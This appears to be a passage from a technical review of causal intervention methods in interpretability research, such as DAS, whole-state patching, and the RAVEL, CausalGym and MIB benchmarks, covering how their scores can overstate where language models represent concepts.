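For example, suppose the head gives 1% of its attention to the word at the site, a·Δ is 0 and |a||Δ| is 10. Copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged. Copying only the component along the best single direction raises the score by 5, which increases the head's attention to that word from 1% to 60%.

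This formula describes the first layer above the site well, but attention often rises most in later layers. It was also no better than simple measures, such as the size of Δ, at predicting where effects would depend on attention. Freezing attention gives firmer evidence. It removed 39% of the summed DAS effect across all sites and 75% at off-route sites, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. The small loss for whole-state patching suggests that freezing does not simply break the network. But attention isn't the only cause. In a second template, about a doctor and a vaccination, DAS had an effect of 0.49 at an off-route site, and 0.43 remained with attention frozen.

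### What survives of a published map

Such a check changes the location claim that CausalGym bases on its negative-polarity map. English allows words such as "ever" after a negative word like "no" but not after "the". The test sentences begin with "No" or "The", followed later by "that", the auxiliary "has" and a main verb. Arora and colleagues inferred from their DAS map that the model passes the negation to "that" in an early layer, to "has" in the middle layers and to the main verb in later ones.

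Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map for Pythia-1b at every layer, and it closely matched the original (rank correlation 0.99). Whole-state patching has its largest effect at the first word through layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" in layers 5 to 8, and at the main verb from layer 9 on. This is the path that Arora and colleagues described, so their main conclusion holds.

DAS has its strongest effect at a different place, the first word, in every layer up to layer 8. From layer 6, DAS produces 1.1 to 1.4 times the full effect there, while intervening on the whole state produces at most 0.06 times. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the learned effect. Choosing the highest-scoring site would therefore place the negation at "No" long after most of it had moved elsewhere. The published map also contains these high scores, but Arora and colleagues don't discuss them in their account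 of the route. The off-route label doesn't catch the problem, because 0.06 is still clearly above zero. Comparing the two effects does catch it, because the DAS effect is at least eighteen times the whole-state effect.

Across the rebuilt maps for all 29 CausalGym tasks, DAS typically scores about twice as high as whole-state patching. But in each layer, whole-state patching has about the same effect in the region where DAS scores highest as it does in its own best region. So the regions where DAS scores highest are usually reasonable in this benchmark, but its higher scores don't mean they are better than the ones identified by whole-state patching.

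Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs. The swap doesn't affect negative polarity, but on 19 of the 29 tasks it makes the intervention use the wrong token for 12% to 100% of the training pairs. When they corrected this in models with up to 410 million parameters, the score for difference in means on these tasks rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. The coding error therefore caused part of DAS's lead over difference in means in the benchmark.

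### The best of many sites

Trying many sites and reporting the best also raises the score. Suppose an experimenter tests 32 layers on 64 pairs each, and the true IIA is 50% everywhere. Each measured IIA has a standard deviation of 6.25 percentage points, so the best of 32 independent results would average about 63%. Results from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the real bias but doesn't eliminate it.

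In an experiment by Tigges and colleagues, a reported sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b restored 109.8% of the logit difference when patched at every position of its best layer. Patching the whole state there gives exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval of 85.0% to 137.4% after allowing for the choice of layer. None of the seven models they tested had an interval entirely above 100%, though one would have without a correction for the small sample.

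In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues likewise report each method's best layer on the test data. Choosing the site on one set of pairs and scoring it on another would remove the bias from the score, but the scores of two neighbouring layers could still be too close to tell apart.

### Testing for one concept and no other

RAVEL's paired tests check whether a subspace isolates a concept. Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for a city's continent. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, replacing the subspace's value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap should not change the completion of "People in Paris speak", which is "French". If that completion becomes "Japanese", either the subspace carries more than the continent or changing the continent also affects the language.

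These two requirements are the two halves of the RAVEL score:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute that give the source's value

Iso = share of prompts about other attributes that keep the base's value

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues found that intervening on its subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. They therefore introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a loss for every attribute that should stay the same. The table gives Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B as percentages.

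| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder represents the state as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The methods below it in the table have more direct supervision, and DAS and MDAS score highest. But a swap that did nothing would score 50%, because it would fail every Cause test and pass every Iso test, and even MDAS is only 10 to 16 points above that baseline.

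All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. This agreement suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from one method's loss, but it doesn't show that a single subspace stores both attributes. If the model computes a city's language from its country, even a perfectly isolated change to the country should also change the language. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the subspace is too broad or that later layers correctly derive one attribute from the other.

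*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a wider range of variables, such as the carried 1 in 12 + 9. Its four tasks range in size from 260 multiple-choice questions about colours to about 75,000 arithmetic problems. A private test set with its own leaderboard makes it harder to choose a site using the data that decides the ranking. The paper recommends studying a mechanism only in models that can do the task. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, solves 95% of the additions, while GPT-2 Small solves none. DAS performed best at finding variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual entries of the state.

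On most of its tasks, MIB ranks methods by how often the output matches the prediction. A method can also score well on this measure because it has an unusually strong effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 16,489 sites where DAS had a stronger effect than whole-state patching, and at 8,800 of them its accuracy was also significantly higher, with medians of 33% and 16%. A method can therefore rank first because it isolates the variable better, because it has a stronger effect, or both. Whole-state patching can't distinguish these explanations when other variables must stay fixed, because it copies those variables too.

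### Which inputs the claim covers

A subspace can also carry a concept for some inputs but not others, and an average over all pairs hides this. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for groups of inputs within which swaps work. They connect two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted answers, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

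The first test used a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate a formula of the form "(A and B) or C". DAS found the formula's final answer at an early site, with an IIA of about 78%. Grouping the inputs showed that the alignment worked among those for which "A and B" is false, where the final answer is the same as C. A separate search then found C at the same site.

A short calculation supports their reading. Suppose the site holds only C, and that A, B and C are independent and each true half the time. If C is true in the source, the swap always gives the predicted answer, "true". If C is false, the swap gives the predicted answer when the base and the source agree on "A and B", which happens in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81%, close to the 78% observed. An IIA of this size can therefore come from a site that holds a different variable.

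Their second case is MDAS on the language attribute in RAVEL. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs, but about 98% within groups dominated by English-speaking and by Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS separated language from other attributes by reducing it to a few coarse clusters.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because when both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is the one the model would have given anyway, so a swap that does nothing also succeeds. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly fail, which is more informative. RAVEL's average could hide this failure, because a subspace that changed the language in 14.3% of cases and never disturbed anything else would still have a Disentangle score of 57%.

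The third case involved no training. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the state at the last token in layer 15 holds the position of the relevant statement. Patching the whole state supported this mainly for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between. A trained subspace can't explain that failure, because none was used. A claim about where a concept is represented can therefore be correct for only part of a task, whether the evidence comes from swapping a trained subspace or the whole state.

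### More than one subspace can pass

Even a perfect score on every input doesn't show that a subspace is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for small networks that compute logical functions. They found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with several subspaces. They suggest this may not matter if an explanation only has to support prediction and control. But it does matter for the claim that a concept occupies one particular subspace.

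The geometry of a single swap shows how such ties arise. Let m be the average difference between the source and base states, and w the direction in which the state affects the answer. If all pairs share the same w, the average effect of swapping along d is approximately

(d·w)(d·m)

If m = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping along m has an effect of 1 × 1 = 1. Swapping along w, rescaled to unit length as (0.71, 0.71), has an effect of 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, but swapping along either has the same effect as patching the whole state.

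In trained models, the angle is usually wider between the direction in which the inputs change the state and the direction the output responds to. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees in the last state before the output. Either direction could be called the concept's direction, and a score based on the output gives no reason to choose one over the other. Researchers who report a learned direction should therefore say which of the two they want to find.

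### What a failed search shows

A low score is no easier to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched for a carry and succeeded on only 1.6% of held-out pairs for one model and 12.5% for the other. The test was strict because the swap had to change one digit of the answer and leave the others alone, whereas the maps above count any significant shift in the odds between two answers. Changing that digit to a different value at random would succeed one time in nine, or 11%, so even the better result is weak evidence of control.

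The probes rule out one explanation, that the models hold no information about the carry. The probes could decode the incoming carry at the end of the prompt, but two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning they were right only 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 57% for guessing. So a search could fail at one of these positions and succeed at another.

The subspace size is a less likely explanation, since Boundless DAS learns it. The amount of training is harder to rule out, because the search had about a twentieth of the training examples that Wu and colleagues used for the price task but had to learn a rotation of the same size.

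The study also tried whole-state patching at layer 27, copying the states of the eight tokens just before the relevant column's calculation. The predicted answer never appeared in 64 new pairs. The optimiser can't have caused this failure, but the site may be wrong, or the model may not use a carry in the textbook sense. The model might also recompute the carry from digits it has already written, in which case changing one stretch of internal states would not be enough. The study leaves open whether the cause is a distributed or nonlinear representation or a limitation of the interventions.

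A failed search is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on something comparable. When Geiger and colleagues found both equality relations in the first layer of their small network but not in the third, the success in the first layer showed that the method and the amount of training were adequate for that network. An equivalent check for the carry would be to run the same search, with as many training pairs, on a model of similar size trained to hold a carry at a known site. If the search found the carry there, the failure in the original models would count against a linear carry at the sites searched. If it failed there too, the original failure would be little evidence about where those models represent the carry.
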